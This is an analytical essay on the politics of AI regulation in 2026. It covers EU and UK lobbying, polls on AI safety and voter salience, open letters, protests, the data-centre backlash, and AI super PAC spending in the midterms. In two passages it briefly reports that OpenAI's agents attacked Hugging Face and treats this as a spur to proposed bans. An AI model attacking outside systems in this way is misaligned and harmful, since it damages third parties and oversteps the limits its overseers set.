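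Only the European Commission can formally propose most EU laws. A member of the European Parliament could not have introduced Sobel's bill, and campaigners have to persuade officials before a draft exists. Ruohonen calls this consultation stage the core of EU lobbying. On data protection, industry and civil society opposed each other at that stage, whereas members' later amendments mostly followed party lines. The Commission's control over proposals helped AI safety groups while the Commission wanted a strong Act, but hurt the civil-society groups that opposed the Omnibus, which the Commission itself proposed. Lobbyists can also work through national governments, as Mistral did with France's.

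Campaign money matters far less than in America. British law limits a party to roughly £34 million at a general election, allows outside groups much less, and bans paid political advertising on television and radio. Leading the Future, an American super PAC, raised $125 million in half a year, more than twice what a British party may spend. Neither companies nor safety advocates in Britain can use a super PAC to threaten or protect MPs. Companies in London and Brussels rely instead on access to ministers and officials. ControlAI and its allies trail them in access by even more than American safety groups trail the industry in election spending.

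## Does public concern about AI become political pressure?

Advocates who can't match the industry's access to ministers or its spending on elections often appeal to public opinion, which is mostly on their side in the United States. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 Gallup survey that asked a national sample of adults to choose between two priorities for government. 80% wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly, 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Keeping the rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

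The question combined two subjects, so someone worried about stolen bank details and someone worried about a rogue superintelligence would both have chosen the first answer. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted or how much delay they would accept. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both safety rules and an American lead, so the survey is weak evidence of public support for a pause.

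Polls with other wordings found similar majorities. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May. In it, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation, and 77% called federal action extremely or very urgent. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in July that 80% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

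### Why a popular cause can lose votes

None of these questions measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters, as distinct from which side they take. Suppose that 80% of voters support a safety bill and 9% oppose it, but only one supporter in 100 would change their vote over it, compared with one opponent in ten. A legislator who backs the bill gains the votes of 0.8% of the electorate and loses those of 0.9%, so she loses votes overall even though the bill has almost nine times as many supporters as opponents. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics likewise predicts that business will do best on issues voters ignore.

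Pollsters have tried to measure how much AI matters to voters in several ways. In October 2026 NBC asked voters to name the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Pew Research Center instead asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote, in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AP-NORC asked which issues should be among the next Congress's highest priorities. It surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*, and National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* gives the result for AI laws. In its November exit poll, NBC asked people how much each of five issues had affected their vote for the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent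 Data Centers a Message* (2026).

| Question | AI | The economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC, October) | 3%, for AI data centres | The most common answer |
| Among Congress's highest priorities (AP-NORC, October) | About 40%, for new AI laws | 80% |
| Very important to your vote (Pew, October) | 44% | 84% |
| Crucial or major factor in your vote (NBC exit poll, November) | 56%, for AI and data centres | 89% |

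Selective quotation can make AI look important (the last row) or unimportant (the first). Its ranking is more stable. AI trailed the economy or living costs in every poll, and it came 11th of 16 issues in Pew's survey and last of five in the exit poll.

### What a prompted question can show

A prompted question names an issue and asks people to rate it. Because respondents rate each issue separately, they can call every one crucial. In the exit poll, 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, which suggests that many voters rated generously. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% gave AI and data centres one of those ratings, with 23% choosing "crucial" and 33% "major".

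Such a question is useful for comparing issues on the same list, or different kinds of voter. Pew found that AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans. Repeating the question later can also show whether the issue is becoming more important to voters. But the answers cannot show that a voter was thinking about AI before the interviewer mentioned it, or that it changed anyone's vote. For example, a lifelong Democrat who hates data centres could truthfully call them a major factor and still have voted Democratic as usual.

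The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% would include both people whose electricity bills have gone up and people who fear human extinction. The result doesn't show how many of each there were.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which most Republicans opposed having a new data centre near them, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, which left voters little choice on the issue. That is plausible, and if it is right, the issue changed what candidates promised more than who won.

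There is some evidence that opposition to data centres also moved votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed local data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But the influence may also run the other way, with people adopting their preferred candidate's opinion of data centres.

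Unprompted questions are a harder test for AI than any in the table, because people will name an issue only if it is already on their minds. For *2026* (2025), AP-NORC asked Americans in December 2025 to name up to five government priorities in their own words. About seven in ten named something economic, 44% named immigration and 41% named healthcare.

### Is AI rising as a priority?

AI was a low priority for the public at the start of 2026, but its importance was rising quickly. In a survey of 8,559 people on 22–25 January by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-leaning firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. It had gained more than any other issue over the previous year.

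A more dramatic claim is that the share of people naming AI as a priority in Navigator Research's polls rose from 7% to 21% in a year. This claim deserves little weight because it is hard to trace to any original Navigator page. Such a rise could also come from a difference in question wording. In March 2025, for *Navigator Update 03.26.2025* (2025), Navigator asked people in electoral battlegrounds to name the single most important issue for Congress to make a top priority. If another survey let people choose several issues, the share for AI could be higher without anyone caring more about it. In *Navigator Update 6.3.26* (2026), more Americans prioritised the government's use of its powers against opponents than Iran, foreign affairs and AI combined.

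Neither party has yet made AI its issue. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI. An ambitious politician can therefore still build a reputation on it, as James Q. Wilson's theory of policy entrepreneurs would suggest. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter AI guardrails. But it is easy to say this about a hypothetical candidate with no other stated positions.

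### Three open letters

An open letter lets advocates show that particular people care about an issue, even when the public is focused on other things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute used one to ask AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to ask governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

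Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, interviewed some of the letter's early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and found that few expected a pause to happen. Human extinction was not everyone's main concern, and many wanted to draw attention to the speed of the race between companies. By that standard the letter did quite well, because it put the idea of a pause in newspapers around the world.

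The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 was much shorter and asked for more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories were also more varied. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had been a senior official under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. In Trumbull's terms this was a better legitimacy coalition, because it was hard to dismiss as a group of computer scientists or of Democrats.

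Legislators in Washington and London proposed bans on superintelligence the following year, but this was after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement may have made it respectable to propose a ban, but it is much less likely to have made a ban urgent.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, came from staff at AI companies. It had fewer famous signatories than the 2025 statement, but they had more credibility on the subject because they knew the systems and risked annoying their employers. They also had power that celebrities lack, because an AI company cannot easily replace its researchers. Pressure from OpenAI's staff helped to stop Greg Brockman's planned gift to Leading the Future.

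That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By October, technology leaders had called for steps to slow AI down, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is the closest any of the three letters came to a response from the people who could act on it. But the attack on Hugging Face, in the same month as the letter, gave those leaders a powerful reason of their own, so the similar titles are weak evidence of influence.

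### Protest

Street protests against advanced AI have been small. About 60 people came to PauseAI's demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and others did the same outside DeepMind. The strikers got interviews, but neither company stopped developing more powerful models.

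Small protests can still help a campaign that has other ways to apply pressure. The demonstrators in London made an accusation about DeepMind's safety promises that parliamentarians repeated two months later when they signed PauseAI's letter. The protest gave the group something to show journalists and legislators, but the volunteers' letters to their own MPs more directly explain why parliamentarians signed.

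The best evidence that protest can change policy comes from far bigger crowds. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues studied the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, when hundreds of thousands of conservatives protested against taxes and spending. Rain kept people at home in some places, more or less at random. Where it stayed dry, more people protested, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. The effect came partly from people who met at the rallies and went on organising afterwards. A protest of sixty people in London can also help people meet, but it is too small to threaten many seats.

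### Data centres

The large protest movement over AI is about data centres rather than AI models. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows angry crowds at local meetings from Minnesota to Virginia, complaining about noise, falling property values, and the electricity and water that data centres use. In November 2026, ten states had 41 local measures on their ballots, 21 of them in Ohio. Opponents of data centres won all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, while Reason counts two defeats. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes, and one in Kansas concerned battery storage.

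Broadband Breakfast describes a typical campaign in Trenton, a small Ohio city, where plans for a data centre became known in 2025. Neighbours collected signatures for a city charter amendment banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and 80% of voters approved it. In Oregon, another Ohio city, opponents of such limits spent over $300,000 and lost. In Utah, state senate president Stuart Adams lost his Republican primary in June after championing a giant AI campus near the Great Salt Lake.

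Olson's theory explains much of the difference between these campaigns and PauseAI's. A data centre turns a diffuse interest into a fairly concentrated one, because the people who live beside it have a lot to lose and can see what they are fighting. They already know each other, and they can get what they want through a town council or a local ballot. The effect of a data centre on their electricity bills is also easier to see than the benefit of a published safety plan.

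Politicians have noticed the public's concern about AI. In Pew's October survey, 61% of voters said they dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, including 43% who dislike them a lot. Only 8% said they like them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election. He lost to a Democrat who promised a firmer halt.

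Some of the anger at data centres over rising electricity bills may be misplaced. Rob Gramlich, an expert on electricity markets, told Broadband Breakfast that data centres were "one of 20 things" raising bills, along with the cost of replacing old equipment. A movement that depends on anger about bills could shrink if they stopped rising.

### Children and jobs

Parents have been among the most effective witnesses against AI companies because they can describe a harm that has already happened. In September 2025, parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee. A month later, Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law also lets people sue if a violation injures them. But on the same day, Newsom vetoed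 a stricter bill, opposed by the industry, that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

Concern about jobs is more widespread and less organised. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. In a Milken Institute-Harris poll that Fortune (2026) reported in May, 80% wanted the government to start preparing programmes to help workers through the transition, and 68% felt they were dealing with the change alone. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that optimism about AI's effect on jobs and the economy had fallen since 2025.

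Unions can turn some of this worry into bargaining power. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that stops studios from forcing them to use AI. They succeeded because studios needed their work. Someone who has already lost a job to AI cannot strike, and most American workers have no union to bargain for them.

### Allies or substitutes?

Safety advocates have been quick to present the backlash as support for their cause. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced by AI, as well as the rising price of energy. Brad Carson of Public First, quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), thinks concern about AI safety will force politicians in both parties to take a critical stance on technology by 2028.

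The polls partly support them. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose a data centre in their community. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026, a third of Americans said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Few politicians had mentioned that fear a year or two earlier, but some now do. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia talked about extinction on election night, NDTV Profit reported. Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, used the election results to argue that the new House majority should protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives" from AI billionaires.

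A broader movement also makes companies' other plans harder to carry out. Parents, unions and opponents of data centres all have reasons to distrust a federal law that would override state rules, and such a coalition helped to defeat the proposed moratorium on state rules in 2025. Blocking data centres might even slow the training of more powerful models, which is what people who want a pause are seeking. Free Press Journal cites an estimate that Texas alone accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030.

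People's own explanations lend some support to the view that more immediate concerns will displace catastrophic risk. When the researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked why respondents opposed local data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. Similarly, far more people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or lost jobs (65%) than of extinction.

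These concerns can also be addressed in ways that don't affect frontier models. By March 2026, 36 states had adopted or were considering electricity tariffs that make the largest customers pay for the costs they add. One consultant has suggested sending neighbours of data centres $300 a year. A company could accept both measures and keep training its next model, or it could build in another state. Worried workers might get retraining, and parents might get better age checks, without anyone outside the company examining whether its model could help make a biological weapon.

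Congress has found it easier to respond to demands about electricity costs than to demands for frontier AI safety. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to protect electricity customers from the costs of large data centres, although Senate Democrats then blocked it. In the middle of that month, the frontier safety bills were still waiting for a vote. Politicians who respond to voters' anger about AI will naturally start with the costs that voters see on their electricity bills.

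The alliance therefore looks more useful for stopping a law than for writing one, because the most popular version of a new AI bill may leave out catastrophic risk. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, found that the most appealing approach to building data centres was to protect consumers from higher costs and environmental damage. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections. Safety groups could ask for these to include duties on the companies that train the models, but her voters may be satisfied with rules on power and water.

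## What did campaign money achieve in the 2026 American elections?

Opponents of data centres won many local votes with little more than petitions and angry meetings, but the contest over who would write national AI rules was far more expensive. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, provided most of the money. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards.

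### A plan borrowed from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge sum, using part of it to punish candidates who favour rules the donors dislike, and spending the rest on allies and possible allies in both parties.

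Attacking a candidate can cost millions, so a group can afford only a few attacks, but other politicians will notice each one. Supporting a candidate usually costs less. Many of the candidates a group supports will win anyway, and its donors care more about having allies in office than about changing who gets elected.

Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, according to HR NEWS (2026). Leading the Future's network set up one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. By July, Citation Needed had counted $24.7 million of the network's spending, including $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it spent attacking Alex Bores. The network had spent nothing opposing Republicans.

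Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, traces the opposition back to 2025, when the industry tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. That attempt brought together consumer advocates, antitrust groups and engineers who had grown rich from AI but feared it. Their network also had a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, as well as a bipartisan one. Candidates would be less afraid of Leading the Future's spending if they could count on help, so Public First had to show that it would spend at least as much to support a candidate as Leading the Future would spend to oppose one.

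### What the two networks spent

NDTV Profit published the fullest count after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

NDTV Profit named one of the uncalled races, the Senate race in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. She lost to the Democrat Scott Colom, who led 49.2% to 48.7% with nearly all the votes counted, according to *Scott Colom makes history with Mississippi Senate win, CNN projects* (Edwards and Skinner, 2026). Leading the Future's final score is therefore 41 or 42 out of 48.

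The two networks' totals add up to $117 million, compared with $79 million in Sataua's report. The lower figure covers only super PAC spending on congressional races. The higher one probably includes state races, running costs and advertising by nonprofits, which election filings show only in part. Public First's $63 million is also self-reported. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined filings showing that its nonprofit, Public First Action, had passed $24.3 million to the three super PACs by early November. Even with the few million dollars that named donors gave them directly, the super PACs are unlikely to account for even half of the $63 million.

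Leading the Future's spending is hard to follow because the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The New York primary

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future had made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, though estimates of his support range from $13 million to $19 million, and the highest includes other pro-safety groups. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to help Micah Lasher, Bores's colleague in the state Assembly. Outside groups spent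 more than $40 million in all, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

Lasher won on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 39.1% and Bores had 35%, HR NEWS reports.

Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, was not friendly to the industry either. Axios reports in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg (2026) adds in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. The industry may still have benefited, since Bores had made AI his main subject and would probably have worked on it more than Lasher will.

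Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He thought the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores also said the attacks had raised the profile of AI as an issue. They may be right, but polls change over a long campaign for many reasons, including, in this case, $15 million of advertising supporting Bores.

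It is also unclear whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite and had endorsements from Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul. Public First spent $15 million for Bores, while Leading the Future and Bloomberg's group together spent about $18 million on the other side. As in the contest model, such fairly even spending can hide large effects on both sides, so we can't infer from the result how Bores would have done if Leading the Future or Public First had ignored him.

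### The donors' retreat

The Bores race made it harder for Leading the Future to raise money. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had already given the group $25 million. After the race, staff protests led him to withdraw a second $25 million in September, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. In mid-October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

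Both networks then spent much less on the general election than they had on the primaries. Sledge found that Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it by 26 October, although it had $34 million available. Public First had spent $1.1 million. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. Leading the Future's explanation was that money did more good in primaries, where it could make a candidate's name known and influence the candidate's approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. This makes sense in a safe seat, because the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, but it doesn't explain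 why the network had spent so little on close general elections. The network finished the year's campaign with just over $20 million, which it may want for 2028.

### Wiener, Rutinel, Foushee and Graham

Public First helped elect two state legislators who had written AI laws to the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won in San Francisco after the network gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, made his record on AI central to his campaign and won the state's 8th district. Each has also had an AI measure vetoed or replaced.

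Public First's money may have mattered most to Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. In March she narrowly survived a primary challenge from Nida Allam, a progressive. Public First's Democratic super PAC had spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, and even a small effect could have decided the result. But as far as reports of the race show, Allam did not oppose AI regulation, so the money may have saved an ally's nomination without defeating an opponent of regulation.

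Leading the Future's worst defeat came in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". News reports gave different sums for the industry's support because they counted different spenders.

| Reported sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over $2 million | American Mission alone |
| More than $4.1 million | Leading the Future's network, in NDTV Profit's count |
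| $4,801,981 | American Mission and Building the Future |

*So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, cites WIRED for the first figure. Building the Future is a newer super PAC that favours data centres and has close links to Leading the Future. The $4.8 million is the best figure for the two groups' combined spending. NDTV Profit's lower sum may come from an earlier count.

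### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these figures mostly reflect which candidates they chose. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and eight who each have a 50% chance, should expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. A second group that backs 17 candidates and raises each one's chance from 40% to 60% should expect about ten to win instead of seven. The second group would have a lower win rate even though only its money changed any results.

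The odds in this example are invented, and Public First's money may have achieved much less. But NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Public First backed fewer candidates and, excluding the Bores race, spent about $3 million on each, compared with a little under $1 million for Leading the Future.

The national swing to the Democrats also decided many races. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) reports that they gained eight Senate seats. American Mission spent over $500,000 each on two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. In Florida, the safety network's Defending Our Values spent about $857,000 backing the Republican, Scott Singer, while the industry's Think Big spent about $260,000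 on his opponent, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by five points, but this doesn't show that the industry's money was more persuasive.

Even Graham's defeat may have had little to do with AI. Donald Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and she lost it by more than four, a swing of about 22 points. Trump won Mississippi by nearly 23 points (The Korea Times, *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator*, 2026) and Hyde-Smith lost it by half a point, a swing of about 23. Leading the Future supported her too, but her opponent campaigned on living costs and healthcare. Voter anger could explain both defeats, even without the nickname about data centres.

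Other big spenders did just as badly. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, including $205 million on a losing Senate candidate in Texas.

Voters also heard little about AI from the two networks. Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise praised or criticised Trump depending on whose votes they wanted. These advertisements may have won votes, but people who voted for McAdams because he opposed Trump were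 not endorsing any plan for AI.

This makes it hard for either network to claim a mandate. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Exit polls suggest that voters had become more hostile to AI, but the election was not a vote on safety plans and audits.

### Can a few attacks frighten the rest?

Leading the Future could have lost most of its races and still succeeded if it had scared legislators away from regulating AI. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, thinks scaring them was the aim. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warned politicians against regulating AI without the industry's involvement,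 and Public First promised to support those who did so.

A simple model shows what the threat depends on. Suppose a legislator expects a benefit worth B from sponsoring an AI bill. She thinks there is a probability p that the industry will attack her for it, and that an attack would raise her chance of losing her seat by q. If the seat is worth V to her, she will sponsor the bill only if

B > p × q × V

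Leading the Future could not make an attack likely for every member of Congress. It had raised more than $140 million by the spring, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. At $8 million each, that would pay for about 17 attacks, and Congress has 535 voting members. But few members write AI bills, so the lead sponsor of one could reasonably expect to be among the first targets. The group might therefore deter the few people whose work matters most.

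Public First tried to lower q by promising to defend its allies. The New York race gave legislators mixed evidence about whether this works. Bores lost despite receiving more outside support than any other candidate the network backed, which might discourage the next sponsor. But he became nationally known and came close to winning. If Calvin is right that the attacks helped him, q was negative, and an ambitious politician might even welcome such attacks.

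The threat had worked better for crypto in 2024, when few voters cared how Congress regulated digital currencies and a candidate gained little by attacking the industry's money. By the autumn of 2026, AI was a more familiar and less popular target. Even crypto's money was much less effective that year. The industry spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate after he lost his seat in 2024, but he won.

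State legislators don't seem to have been very frightened. New York and Illinois both enacted their laws after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, and Doug Fiefia criticised AI super PACs during his winning campaign in Utah. But these are only the visible cases. A member of Congress who quietly dropped an idea for a bill would leave no record, a problem Matthew Crenson also faced when he studied air pollution in Gary.

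Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden who works for the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that legislators would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He is probably right while AI stays in the news. In a quieter year the spending could worry legislators more, because they might still remember what happened to Bores, while few voters would notice a vote on an audit clause.

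### When a supported candidate changes his mind

Politicians can accept a group's help and then go against its wishes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

Donalds had no contract with the group to break, since an explicit promise of policy in return for money could amount to bribery. Once he had won, the group could only hope for gratitude or threaten to oppose him at the next election. He had more to fear from Florida's voters than from the group. His Republican predecessor, Ron DeSantis, had already defended the state's right to regulate AI.

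McAdams, one of the group's main beneficiaries, may also disappoint it. After the election he called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the group's position and spoke of protecting American innovation. We can't tell whether the money influenced him, because the group may have chosen him for views he already held.

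The spending could still buy access, which is less visible than a change of position. A grateful member of Congress might take a lobbyist's call while a committee is revising a bill, and that may be all an industry needs to weaken a clause. Donalds's case shows that campaign support does not guarantee loyalty, but one governor's public position is poor evidence about dozens of private conversations in Congress.

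### What the new Congress can do

The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to this threshold after the election and told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition.

Even if all 44 Republican senators supported a law overriding state AI rules, it would still need the votes of 16 Democrats, and House Democratic leaders would have to schedule a vote. Leading the Future therefore has good reason to keep befriending Democrats. Public First needs Republicans for the same reason. It supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won, and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. But support for one kind of safeguard does not commit either of them to a law on audits.

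Without Republican votes, the majority can hold hearings, use committee subpoenas to demand documents from AI companies, and refuse to schedule a preemption bill. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Miller and colleagues that the companies would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. An investigation can't make a developer change its safety plan, but it could uncover incidents or weak controls that persuade a few more senators to support a law. Democrats could also try to attach safety rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption. The bill would still need 60 votes, but opposing it would be politically harder.

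The main legislative move in the weeks after the election was Lori Trahan's new outline for the FRONTIER Act. It did not have her Republican co-sponsor's agreement, so it did nothing to solve the problem in the Senate. Wiener and Rutinel can write their own bills when they take their seats, but as new members they will not control a committee.

Members who sponsor those bills will face re-election in 2028, and Leading the Future has said it will spend in that campaign too. Guardrails Alliance, the newer safety group, plans to oppose the candidates the AI industry supports. It spent over $1 million in 2026 on campaigns against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both candidates lost, so legislators have to worry about safety groups' money as well as the industry's.
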